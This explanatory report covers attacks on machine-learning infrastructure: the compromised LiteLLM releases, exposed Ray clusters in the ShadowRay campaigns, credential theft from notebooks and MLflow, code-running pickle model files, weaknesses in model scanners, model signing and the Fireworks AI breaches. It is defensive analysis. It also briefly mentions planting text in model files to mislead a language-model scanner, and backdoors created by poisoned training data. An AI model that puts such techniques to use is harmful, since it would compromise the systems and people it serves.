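Pinning means telling the installer exactly which version of a package to use. The March attack is unusually direct evidence that it works. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies, and LiteLLM reports that customers who ran it were unaffected, while people who installed the package during those hours without naming a version got the malware.

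Pinning a version number is not always enough, because the same label can be moved to different code, as happened with the trivy-action tags. Adding a hash ties the pin to the file's contents, so the installer rejects any file that differs. A hash would also have exposed the fake torchtriton, although people who test nightly builds want new code every day and seldom pin it. The pins have to cover indirect dependencies too, since many people received LiteLLM through another package. Pins eventually have to be updated, and a developer who updated to 1.82.8 while it was available would have recorded the malware's hash, so every later check would have passed.

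A waiting period reduces that risk. Dholakia and Jaff plan a "cooldown" before their build system accepts a new version of any package. A one-day wait would have protected LiteLLM's users, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. The malicious Trivy release would have required a longer wait, because it came out on 19 March and Docker was still removing infected images on 23 March.

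Waiting helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. McMahon found it because of the attackers' mistake, and less conspicuous malware might have gone unnoticed for more than a week. However, Sonatype reports that its automated tools blocked both versions within seconds of publication, so detection does not depend entirely on people who install a release early. The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes, so developers need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

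The theft of the publishing token was the easiest step in the attack to prevent. LiteLLM now runs its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. If it had done so in March, the malicious version of Trivy could have reached only public source code and whatever the scan needed. Training teams can apply the same principle by testing new packages on a machine that has no access to checkpoints or cloud accounts.

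PyPI's Trusted Publisher system removes the need for a stored token. The build service proves to PyPI which project's job is running, and PyPI issues that job an upload token that expires within minutes. With this system, the attackers would have had no reusable PyPI token to steal from LiteLLM's environment. They could still have tried to run code inside the publishing job and request a token from there, so the system works best when that job runs on an isolated machine.

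Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a package. The malicious March versions did not come from LiteLLM's build system, so they could not have carried a genuine record from it. But such a record protects users only if their installer rejects packages without one. After the attack, LiteLLM did a similar check by hand, comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code on GitHub, and found that they matched.

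Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. If the Trivy token taken in late February had expired within hours, the attackers would probably have had to break in again before 19 March. At Mercor, the intruder had access for up to a week. Credentials that lasted an hour would have shortened that, unless malware was still running on Mercor's machines and could collect new ones. Mercor has since started replacing its keys regularly, which limits how long a stolen key works but helps less than automatic expiry.

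Two simpler measures are also worthwhile. The first is to install fewer packages. LiteLLM was not affected by the May attack on Mistral's package because it contacts Mistral's service directly over the web and had never installed the package. The second is to block outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses. If a training cluster could reach only a short list of approved sites, malware on it would have had trouble sending anything to models.litellm.cloud.

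### The October attack

In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, after the project had rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and signed releases. Dholakia and Jaff had intended the signatures to protect users even if someone stole the publishing credentials. This time the attackers took over the release process itself, which then built, signed and published their malware.

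Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled this one. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token only to propose changes to code, but this one gave full control of every repository.

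The attacker used it to run jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then tried to change the release process through the normal channels, but the change failed because it lacked approval. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the process at a malicious copy of the code. Publishing had also required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule a few days earlier so that it could release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now approve a release, and the attacker started one with a stolen token and approved it with another.

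Version 1.107.0 was available on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites figures from Wiz that put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

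The official Docker image, which had been safe in March, was also infected and remained available until 14:20. Anyone who downloaded the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" during that time got the malware. Checking signatures did not help because the signatures were genuine. A strict provenance check might have caught the unfamiliar source repository, but an attacker with the owner's powers could have put the malware in the real repository.

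The defences on the users' side worked better. Projects that were pinned to an earlier version or waited a day before upgrading were safe. At LiteLLM, cancelling the exposed key in May would have closed this route, and a token limited to proposing changes would have given the attacker far less power. Keeping the office device in the approval process might have stopped the release or at least forced the attacker to be more conspicuous, though Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that requirement as well.

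In response, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and replaced all its tokens. LiteLLM (2026) reports that it has signed releases without a stored signing key since November. This prevents the theft of a signing key, but the October attacker did not need to steal one.

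## Exposed training clusters: the Ray framework

Ray, a program that runs many training clusters, ran code from anyone who sent it, so attackers often needed only a network connection. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM had to steal credentials first. Criminals have exploited Ray since at least early 2024, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs, but the same access would let them copy or alter a model.

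### How Ray runs a job

Ray, maintained by the company Anyscale, is a framework for running Python programs on a cluster of machines. A developer marks the parts of a program that can run at the same time, and Ray distributes them across the cluster. One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others and assigns the work. Anyscale says that Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use Ray.

Developers can submit jobs through the dashboard, a web service on the head node. A job can be a Python program or any other command. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run code on the cluster. The designers expected the surrounding network to keep strangers out. According to Ray's security guide, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster."

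### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found the open job interface in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. They and two other groups reported five flaws to Anyscale, which fixed four. The fifth, the missing login, received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale denied that the missing login was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray is designed to run code sent over the network. In its view, anyone who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run code, so the lack of a password gives them nothing extra. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect network security, leaving only "the facade of security".

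Some evidence supports this fear. LiteLLM's gateway requires a key, but many operators kept the one from the examples. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 gateways on the internet, and 294 of them accepted the example key.

The researchers base their case on how people install Ray and what an intruder could take. Bishop Fox warned that an intruder could get any data, scripts or files stored in a cluster. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* quotes Bishop Fox's finding that an intruder could also obtain "highly privileged" credentials from a cluster in Amazon's cloud. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* adds that many ready-made installation templates made the dashboard listen on every network connection,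 and that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged users to expose it. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard had a job interface. A machine-learning engineer could therefore follow the instructions and open a cluster to the internet without realising it.

Anyscale described its software correctly, but the researchers were better at predicting what users would do with it. In 2023 the company accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release, which it did two years later.

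### How the "disputed" label hid the flaw

When a vendor rejects a report, the entry in the CVE catalogue can be marked "disputed", but the catalogue's managers do not decide who is right. Many security scanners skip disputed entries, and Google's open-source vulnerability database did not contain this one when Oligo looked in early 2024, so a security team could scan its Ray cluster and miss it.

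Besides the label, the entry's version list was a problem. It names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but later versions had the same open interface, so a scanner that matched version numbers could miss them. There was also no patched version to recommend. A scanner that reads only code and package lists cannot determine whether Ray is dangerous, because that depends on the network around it.

Coverage has improved since then. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in Google's database, now lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), from the US government's vulnerability database, still tags it as "disputed" and includes Anyscale's position and a note that newer versions offer a login.

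### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers in hundreds of clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The victims included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* records Anyscale's reply that it had received no reports of exploitation. Both statements can be true, because owners who had not noticed a compromise would not have reported it.

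Most of the clusters that Oligo found were running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers a remote command line. On some machines, the job history showed that attackers had copied the file of scrambled user passwords. Oligo also found these credentials within the intruders' reach:

- passwords for production databases
- SSH keys, which could open other machines built from the same template
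- tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- tokens for Hugging Face, a public library of models, that allowed their holder to replace a company's published models
- access to cloud accounts and to Kubernetes

Attackers with this access could have stolen models or altered them during training, but Oligo describes no case in which they did.

Oligo dates the campaign to September 2023 on indirect evidence. An internet address involved in one attack had been accepting connections since then, but the first miner Oligo found was installed on 21 February 2024. Oligo also values the computing power that attackers might have compromised at almost a billion dollars. That estimate is based on the price of renting such machines, up to $858,480 a year each, so it is a poor measure of what the attackers earned.

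Anyscale responded with a free tool for finding exposed clusters, but Ray still had no login, and the attacks continued. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. It reports more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Exposure clearly grew, but it is uncertain by how much. The count overstates the number of potential victims because it includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The article also describes the growth as tenfold, which does not fit a rise from a few thousand to more than 230,000.

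The second campaign made more use of Ray itself. After getting into a cluster, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine, which is an ordinary use of the scheduler. Infected clusters then searched the internet for other open dashboards. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

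They also tried to stay unnoticed. Their program claimed about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave its processes the names of normal system services. On one cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Several gangs were competing for the same machines, and some scripts killed any process, other than the gang's own miner, that used more than a quarter of a processor, as a training job easily would.

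One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another victim's server, a shared drive held 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers took database credentials, but say only that the attackers could have stolen models. Toyama (2026) found in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* that by January 2026, established botnets (networks of hijacked machines) had also begun to use the flaw.

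The public job histories, the mining accounts and the removal of the attackers' code repositories leave little doubt that the attacks happened, although Oligo sells software that detects such attacks and so benefits from alarm about them.

### What Ray changed

Anyscale announced token authentication for Ray three days after Oligo's second report. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, explains that all parts of a cluster share a token, a long secret string, and reject requests without it. The feature arrived in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025 but was off by default. That default received its own CVE, and Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* describes it as "an insecure default configuration".

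In August 2026 a different flaw showed why the login mattered even on a private network. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by checking the text a browser sends to identify itself, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that text. Attackers could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat an outside website and a program on the user's own computer as the same site. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious page or was shown a malicious advertisement, an attacker could then run commands on the laptop.

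A token stops this attack because the malicious page cannot read it, whereas a firewall does not because the developer's browser is already inside the network. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-62593, almost nine months before CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

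Anyscale had changed its position by then. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other" and recommends tokens on laptops as well as in production, although tokens were still optional.

Ray 2.59 made token logins a partial default for clusters on a single machine. A cluster started from within a Python program creates its own token. A cluster that an administrator starts by hand uses a token if it finds one, and otherwise runs without a login and prints a warning. According to Ray's documentation in mid-November 2026, version 2.61 will extend the default to clusters of many machines. Ray's development documentation adds that, from that version, a cluster started by hand without a token will not run unless its owner has explicitly switched authentication off. The large clusters that train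 models will therefore be the last to get a login by default, three years after the dispute began.

Existing clusters get none of this until someone upgrades them, and a pin keeps an unsafe version of Ray in place until someone changes it. Saglam advises looking for old copies in lists of pinned versions, container images, build machines and long-lived notebooks.

### Notebooks, trackers and model registries

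Ray is one of several services around a training run that hold credentials or models. Hawkins, a tester on IBM's X-Force Red team, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, studied the others in *Becoming the trainer*. It divides a typical training environment into four components.

| Component | What it holds | Use to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook (a web page in which researchers write and run code) | Passwords and keys for other services; addresses of tracking servers | Logging in to those services |
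| Cloud machines that run the training | Credentials in environment variables; training code; sometimes data | Reaching trackers and data stores |
| Artifact storage | Weights and other files from each training run | Stealing or replacing a model |
| Model registry | A list of the best models and their versions | Choosing which model to steal or replace |

An experiment tracker such as MLflow, an open-source program, records the settings and results of each run and often includes a model registry. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an intruder enters a company through a phishing message, gains more privileges on its office network and gets onto a data scientist's computer. The intruder uses credentials found there to log in to the company's account on Azure ML, Microsoft's training service. A notebook in that account contains the MLflow username and password in plain text, which the intruder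 can use to list and download the company's models. Every login uses valid credentials, so a defence that looks only for failed passwords or malware could miss the theft.

The intruder can also get in through the training code, by finding an access token for the code repository on a shared office drive and adding a few lines to a training project. Automated systems often fetch and run the latest code, so the training machine in the cloud eventually opens a connection to the intruder. The intruder may then find credentials for the tracker and the company's data stores in the machine's environment variables.

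In two scenarios on SageMaker, Amazon's training service, an intruder needs little access to steal or replace a model. Permission to read the registry and its storage is enough to steal one. An intruder with read-only access to SageMaker can also replace a model if they have permission to write to the storage. The registry points to files kept elsewhere, so locking it does not protect a model if too many people can change those files.

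Hawkins and colleagues carried out these attacks in tests for clients, but they do not report how many clients were vulnerable. All seven scenarios also assume that the attacker can first obtain a valid credential, for instance from a public code repository.

In August 2026, attackers exploited a bug in the experiment tracker MLflow to steal cloud credentials, as Arghire (2026) reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. The bug was in a function that tests whether MLflow can send notifications to a web address, which required no login. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), MLflow checked the first address but then followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could therefore redirect it to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a machine obtains its own credentials, and MLflow would return the reply. SecurityWeek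 cites the security firm WatchTowr, which saw attacks within hours of the flaw getting its CVE number. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

### Defences

A login that is off by default mainly protects people who already know about the danger. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services on the internet, only 2% of which had a login at the web level. Some of the others may check users another way, but few operators seem to add protection that the software does not require.

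Ray's tokens would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from submitting jobs, but they offer only basic protection. Everyone on a cluster uses the same token, it never expires, and Ray keeps it in an unencrypted file. Malware like that in LiteLLM could read the file from inside a job. The token also crosses the network in readable form unless the operator encrypts the connection. On Kubernetes, Ray can instead grant access user by user, so an administrator can shut out one person without replacing the shared token.

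**Network isolation.** The dashboard should accept connections only from a private network or through an encrypted tunnel. If outsiders need access, a proxy with its own login can sit in front of it. This would also have blocked the ShadowRay attacks, even on old versions of Ray. Anyscale's *KubeRay v1.7* describes new support for network rules and automatic encryption certificates in the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes. Isolation does not stop machines inside the boundary from submitting work to a cluster that has no login. An attacker needs only one infected laptop there, so the boundary should contain as few machines as possible.

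Limits on outgoing traffic have to cover addresses as well as ports, because the miners in the second campaign sent encrypted data through the port that websites normally use.

**Separate accounts for each job.** Many of the clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign ran with full administrator rights, so an intruder gained those rights too. A job that prepares data needs to read one dataset and write another, but it doesn't need access to the storage that holds finished weights. KubeRay can create a separate token for each job's cluster, and an operator can pair this with a cloud account limited to that job's files. If code escapes from its container to the host, it may still be able to reach other jobs on the same machine.

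Hawkins similarly recommends that researchers use a separate account for training systems, protected by a second login factor. Notebooks should fetch passwords from a secrets manager when they need them, and access tokens should expire. These measures are somewhat less convenient for researchers, but if the notebook had not contained a plain-text password, the intruder in the MLflow scenario would have needed another way in.

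**Searching for one's own exposed services.** Anyscale's 2024 tool, *Ray Open Ports Checker*, has an outside server try to connect to a cluster's internal ports. If a connection succeeds, Anyscale advises the owner to confirm the result, shut the cluster down at once and treat everything the cluster could reach as at risk. A clean result means only that the server could not connect from the internet. Someone in the same office might still be able to connect, so operators also need to search their internal networks and check which network interfaces each dashboard listens on. They should repeat the search regularly, because a researcher can start a new cluster at any time.

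Logs can reveal an intruder who has a valid login. Hawkins wrote searches that flag an account which lists a company's models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. A researcher updating a model might do the same, so somebody has to check each alert. The hidden miner on the A100 cluster suggests that comparing Ray's figures for GPU use with readings taken directly from the hardware could expose stolen computing power.

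## Model files that run code when opened

Some model files contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens them. An intruder who swaps such a file for a model in a company's registry may gain control of the machine that loads it, as well as of the model's answers. An outsider can try the same thing without breaking in, by publishing a malicious model and waiting for somebody to download it.

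Training teams routinely load other people's models to fine-tune them, filter data, grade answers or compare them with their own models. The machines that load these models often hold credentials, datasets or unreleased weights.

### How a program rebuilds a saved model

A running program keeps a model in memory as connected objects, such as grids of weights, the layers that use them and settings. A file is a sequence of bytes, so saving a model means turning the objects into bytes (serialization), and loading it means rebuilding the objects from those bytes (deserialization).

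Python's built-in format for saving objects is pickle, which PyTorch uses for its model files and checkpoints. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for building the objects, and an interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. Most of the instructions are harmless, like creating a number or adding an item to a list. But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, such as one that reads weights from another file. Pickle therefore has an instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it with arguments from the file.

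The file holds only the function's name, and Python looks for the function itself among the software on the reader's machine. By default there is no limit on which function a file can name, so it can be one that runs system commands. Python's *pickle*, the official documentation of the format, illustrates this with a harmless file of 35 bytes. Its instructions do the following:

1. Import `system`, a function that passes a command to the operating system.
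2. Create the text "echo hello world", a command that prints two words.
3. Package the text as the function's argument.
4. Call the function.
5. Stop.

Anyone who loads this file sees "hello world" on the screen. Loading what looks like data runs a command with all the permissions of the user's program. An attacker could put a harmful command in the same place and include a working model in the file so that nothing seems wrong afterwards.

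*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that pickle's documentation warns "Only unpickle data you trust", and that the danger has been public knowledge since at least 2011. It also reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker a remote command line.

Checkpoints carry the same risk inside a company. An intruder who can write to the storage that holds them could plant a malicious checkpoint that runs code on the training machines the next time a job resumes.

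### Safetensors

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each grid of weights by name, with its dimensions, its number type and its position in the file. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory after reading the header. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so nobody could write the "hello world" file in it. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure and note that it has passed independent security audits.

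A file this simple does not contain the whole model. The program also needs code that defines the layers and how they connect, which it usually gets from an installed library. If that code comes from a stranger, loading the model is as risky as before. Some models also come with a list of packages to install, any of which could be compromised.

The library that loads a model file can also introduce a risk. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three open-source libraries could run code from a model's metadata, the descriptive settings stored with the weights. The libraries came from Nvidia, Salesforce, and a collaboration between Apple and a Swiss university. All three passed the settings to Hydra, a configuration tool that can call any Python function named in them. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* lists safetensors among the formats whose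 metadata can carry such settings. The weights in a safetensors file are still harmless, but a careless library can call a function named in the file's metadata.

Pickle is becoming less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one includes older repositories. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM still published pickle files in some of the newer repositories.

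A repository that offers safetensors files may also contain pickle files. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle copy in place, and some people who fine-tune a safetensors model add a pickle file with their training settings. A team that wants only safetensors should download those files by name instead of downloading the whole repository.

### Settings labelled "safe"

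PyTorch offers a compromise for people who still need pickle. With the option `weights_only=True`, it reads a pickle file but blocks imports of anything outside a short list of approved functions and classes. This has been the default since version 2.6.

Before that version, the option had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434. The advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou, who showed that a model file could run commands even with the option on. PyTorch's documentation had described loading files this way as safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, dates the flaw's publication to 18 April 2025 and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or 9.8 on an older scale. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, in which users had to turn the option on themselves, so it exposed people who had done so for protection. Version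 2.6.0 fixed it. Cherny's *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (2026) describes another PyTorch flaw that bypasses the same option.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan, 2025) is the broadest study of such settings. It covers five frameworks for building models (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs for sharing them (Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). Of the hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. PyTorch Hub downloads code from a GitHub repository and runs it.

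The researchers then looked for flaws in Keras's "safe mode" and in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models. Both are advertised as safe and able to store a complete model in one file. By reading the source code, the researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run whatever code an attacker chose.

| Software | Flaw | Main CVE |
|---|---|---|
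| Keras | A file could present an ordinary Python function as a layer of the model | CVE-2025-1550 |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off | CVE-2025-9906 |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and users got no warning | CVE-2025-9905 |
| Skops | The safety check covered an object's type but not which part of the object the file used | CVE-2025-54413 |
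| Skops | The safety check and the loader used different parts of a function's name | CVE-2025-54412 |
| Skops | A tool for writing model descriptions silently fell back on pickle-style loading | CVE-2025-54886 |

Keras and Skops describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format that cannot run code by itself. But the software that loads the file turns this text into objects and function calls, so a gap in its checks lets a malicious file run code, just as an unrestricted pickle does. Safetensors avoids this problem because its files contain only tensors and basic metadata.

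The Keras developers fixed all six flaws, although Google's security team at first declined to treat the third as a vulnerability. The team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, and that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras developers then fixed it in version 3.11.3. Many users will not have the fixes, since Keras versions from 2023 were still being downloaded more than most newer releases.

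Several weeks after the flaws became public, the team also uploaded its test files to the hub, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face runs several scanners on each file and displays the most severe result. It labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and never finished checking a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe" because none of the scanners could read their format, Skops. It also labelled a Keras model "Unsafe", although the model's custom layer was harmless.

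Labels like these affect how people judge risk. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running short loading scripts. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number who worried that the file might run code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's option had a smaller effect, raising comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and cutting the number who worried from 28 to 13. Scanning also reassured people, and 39 of the 53 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub like Hugging Face.

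The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole field. The safer settings do block the simplest attacks, so people were right to prefer them, but they should not have stopped thinking about the danger altogether. Four of the eight people who still worried about Keras were cybersecurity specialists.

### How scanners judge a file

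A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and checks the names of the functions and classes the file would import against a list. ModelScan flags only names on its list of dangerous ones, whereas Fickling flags any name that is not on its list of safe ones. PickleScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and also flags names that are on neither.

A list of dangerous names is never complete, because Python has a huge number of packages and many contain a function that can run commands. A list of safe names can block harmless models. For example, Fickling accepts only a few basic Python types by default, but most models also need functions from a machine-learning library.

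A function's name is often not enough to show whether a file is malicious. The Python function `getattr`, which looks up part of an object, is useful to attackers, but YOLO, a popular family of image recognition models, also needs it to rebuild its layers. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their collection that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them versions of YOLO, and found nothing malicious.

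Three studies have measured how often these tools are wrong. Kellas and colleagues tested 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, used 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 containing attacks of their own design. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The table gives the share of malicious models each tool missed, then the share of harmless models it flagged or blocked.

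| Tool | 336 models (August 2025) | 6,000 models (July 2026) | 1,051 models (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | 100% missed, 0% false alarms | 0% missed, 28.7% false alarms |
| ModelScan | 10.7% missed, 6.3% false alarms | 100% missed, 0% false alarms | 8.4% missed, 4.9% false alarms |
| Fickling | Not tested | 0% missed, 94.5% false alarms | 1.2% missed, 99.5% false alarms |
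| PyTorch's `weights_only` option | 0% missed, 37.7% false alarms | 32% missed, 1.8% false alarms | Not tested |

PickleScan's results differ so much because the researchers chose their models differently. The attacks in the July 2026 study work only if the victim also installs a package or downloads an extra file, and the scanners check only the model. A team that installs only packages from a pinned and reviewed list would avoid most of these attacks. The lack of false alarms in that study is unsurprising because the harmless models had already passed Hugging Face's scanners, including PickleScan.

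The October figures leave out files that a tool could not read. ModelScan could not read about a fifth of the files tested, and all three scanners failed on seven malicious files with unusual packaging. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) found the same weakness on a larger scale. It identified 22 ways machine-learning software can end up loading a pickle, and scanners missed 19 of them. A cautious team should therefore reject any file its scanner cannot read.

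Fickling misses almost no malicious models, but it also flags nearly every harmless one, so its warnings are of little use. Even PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 28.7% is a problem because malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier project that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or roughly one in 8,400. If that is typical, PickleScan would raise about 2,400 false alarms for each malicious model. If malicious models were ten times as common, it would still raise about 240, and people who see that many false alarms tend to start ignoring the warnings.

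Newer tools look at how a file uses a function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the loading process without carrying out the risky steps, then asks a language model whether those steps fit the normal rebuilding of a model. It caught all 92 malicious models, flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, and took about four seconds per file. These are its designers' own results, and they depend on the language model used. DITTO missed 24 attacks with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also try to mislead the language model by planting text in the file, although DITTO withstood a simple attempt.

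PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, reads the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions such a model needs, and blocks the rest during loading, rather than trying to detect attacks. It stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's option. An attacker might still find a way to combine the permitted functions into something harmful.

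A team that has to use a pickle model can avoid relying on these tools by opening the file on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, saving the weights as safetensors, and copying only the new file to the training cluster. Malicious code in the original could take over the isolated machine and perhaps alter the weights, but it could not reach the cluster through the new file, which holds only numbers and labels.

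### Signing a model

A scanner examines what is in a file, while a signature shows where the file came from. Signing works in four steps:

1. **Hash.** The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the settings, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. **Signature.** The software signs the list with a private key, which only the publisher holds. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a new one without the private key. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, issues a certificate that links a temporary key to the publisher's account or build job, so the publisher has no permanent key for a thief to take.
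3. **Public log.** The software records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. If a thief signs something in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the entry there.
4. **Check before loading.** The user's software calculates the hashes again, compares them with the signed list, and verifies the signature and the log entry. It also confirms that the signer is the publisher the user expected. If any check fails, it refuses to open the file.

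Software has to check a model's signature before loading the model, because a malicious pickle runs during loading. The software should also reject files that are missing from the signed list, since an attacker could otherwise add a pickle to a properly signed model. The user needs to know in advance whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own account.

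Signing is also useful inside a company. If each training job signs the checkpoints it writes, and the next job checks the signatures before resuming, an intruder who can only write to storage cannot replace a checkpoint unnoticed. Python's documentation suggests a simpler method for pickle files, HMAC, in which the writer and reader share a secret key. This suits a single cluster but not public models, because anyone who can check a file can also forge one.

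If a model is signed, users don't have to trust the hub that stores it, which matters because intruders can get into hubs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI models being tested before release caused a security incident that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. An intruder who changed a signed model on a hub could not sign it again in the publisher's name without also getting into the publisher's account or signing system. The attackers did this in the second LiteLLM attack by making the project's own release process sign their malware.

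A valid signature also doesn't show what the model learned. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned documents that created a backdoor, the signed model still passes every check. The safetensors format stops a file from running code, but it can still store the weights of a backdoored model.

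## Shared GPUs, cloud hosts and firmware

In October 2026, intruders broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach the development machines of one of its customers, Fireworks AI. Fireworks runs and fine-tunes open models for more than 10,000 companies, so its systems hold other firms' data and half-trained models. Many developers train on computers they do not own and may share with strangers, so they depend on the owner to isolate customers from one another and keep the hardware free of malware.

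### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks had already discovered a different breach on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables, including customers' stored keys and tokens, from evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to models or training data. After an investigation with Palo Alto Networks, its notice of 9 November added account and billing information to the list of affected data and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports. Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

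The intruders attacked the cloud provider on 23 October and used it a day later to reach Fireworks' development machines. There they ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the notice quoted by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data.

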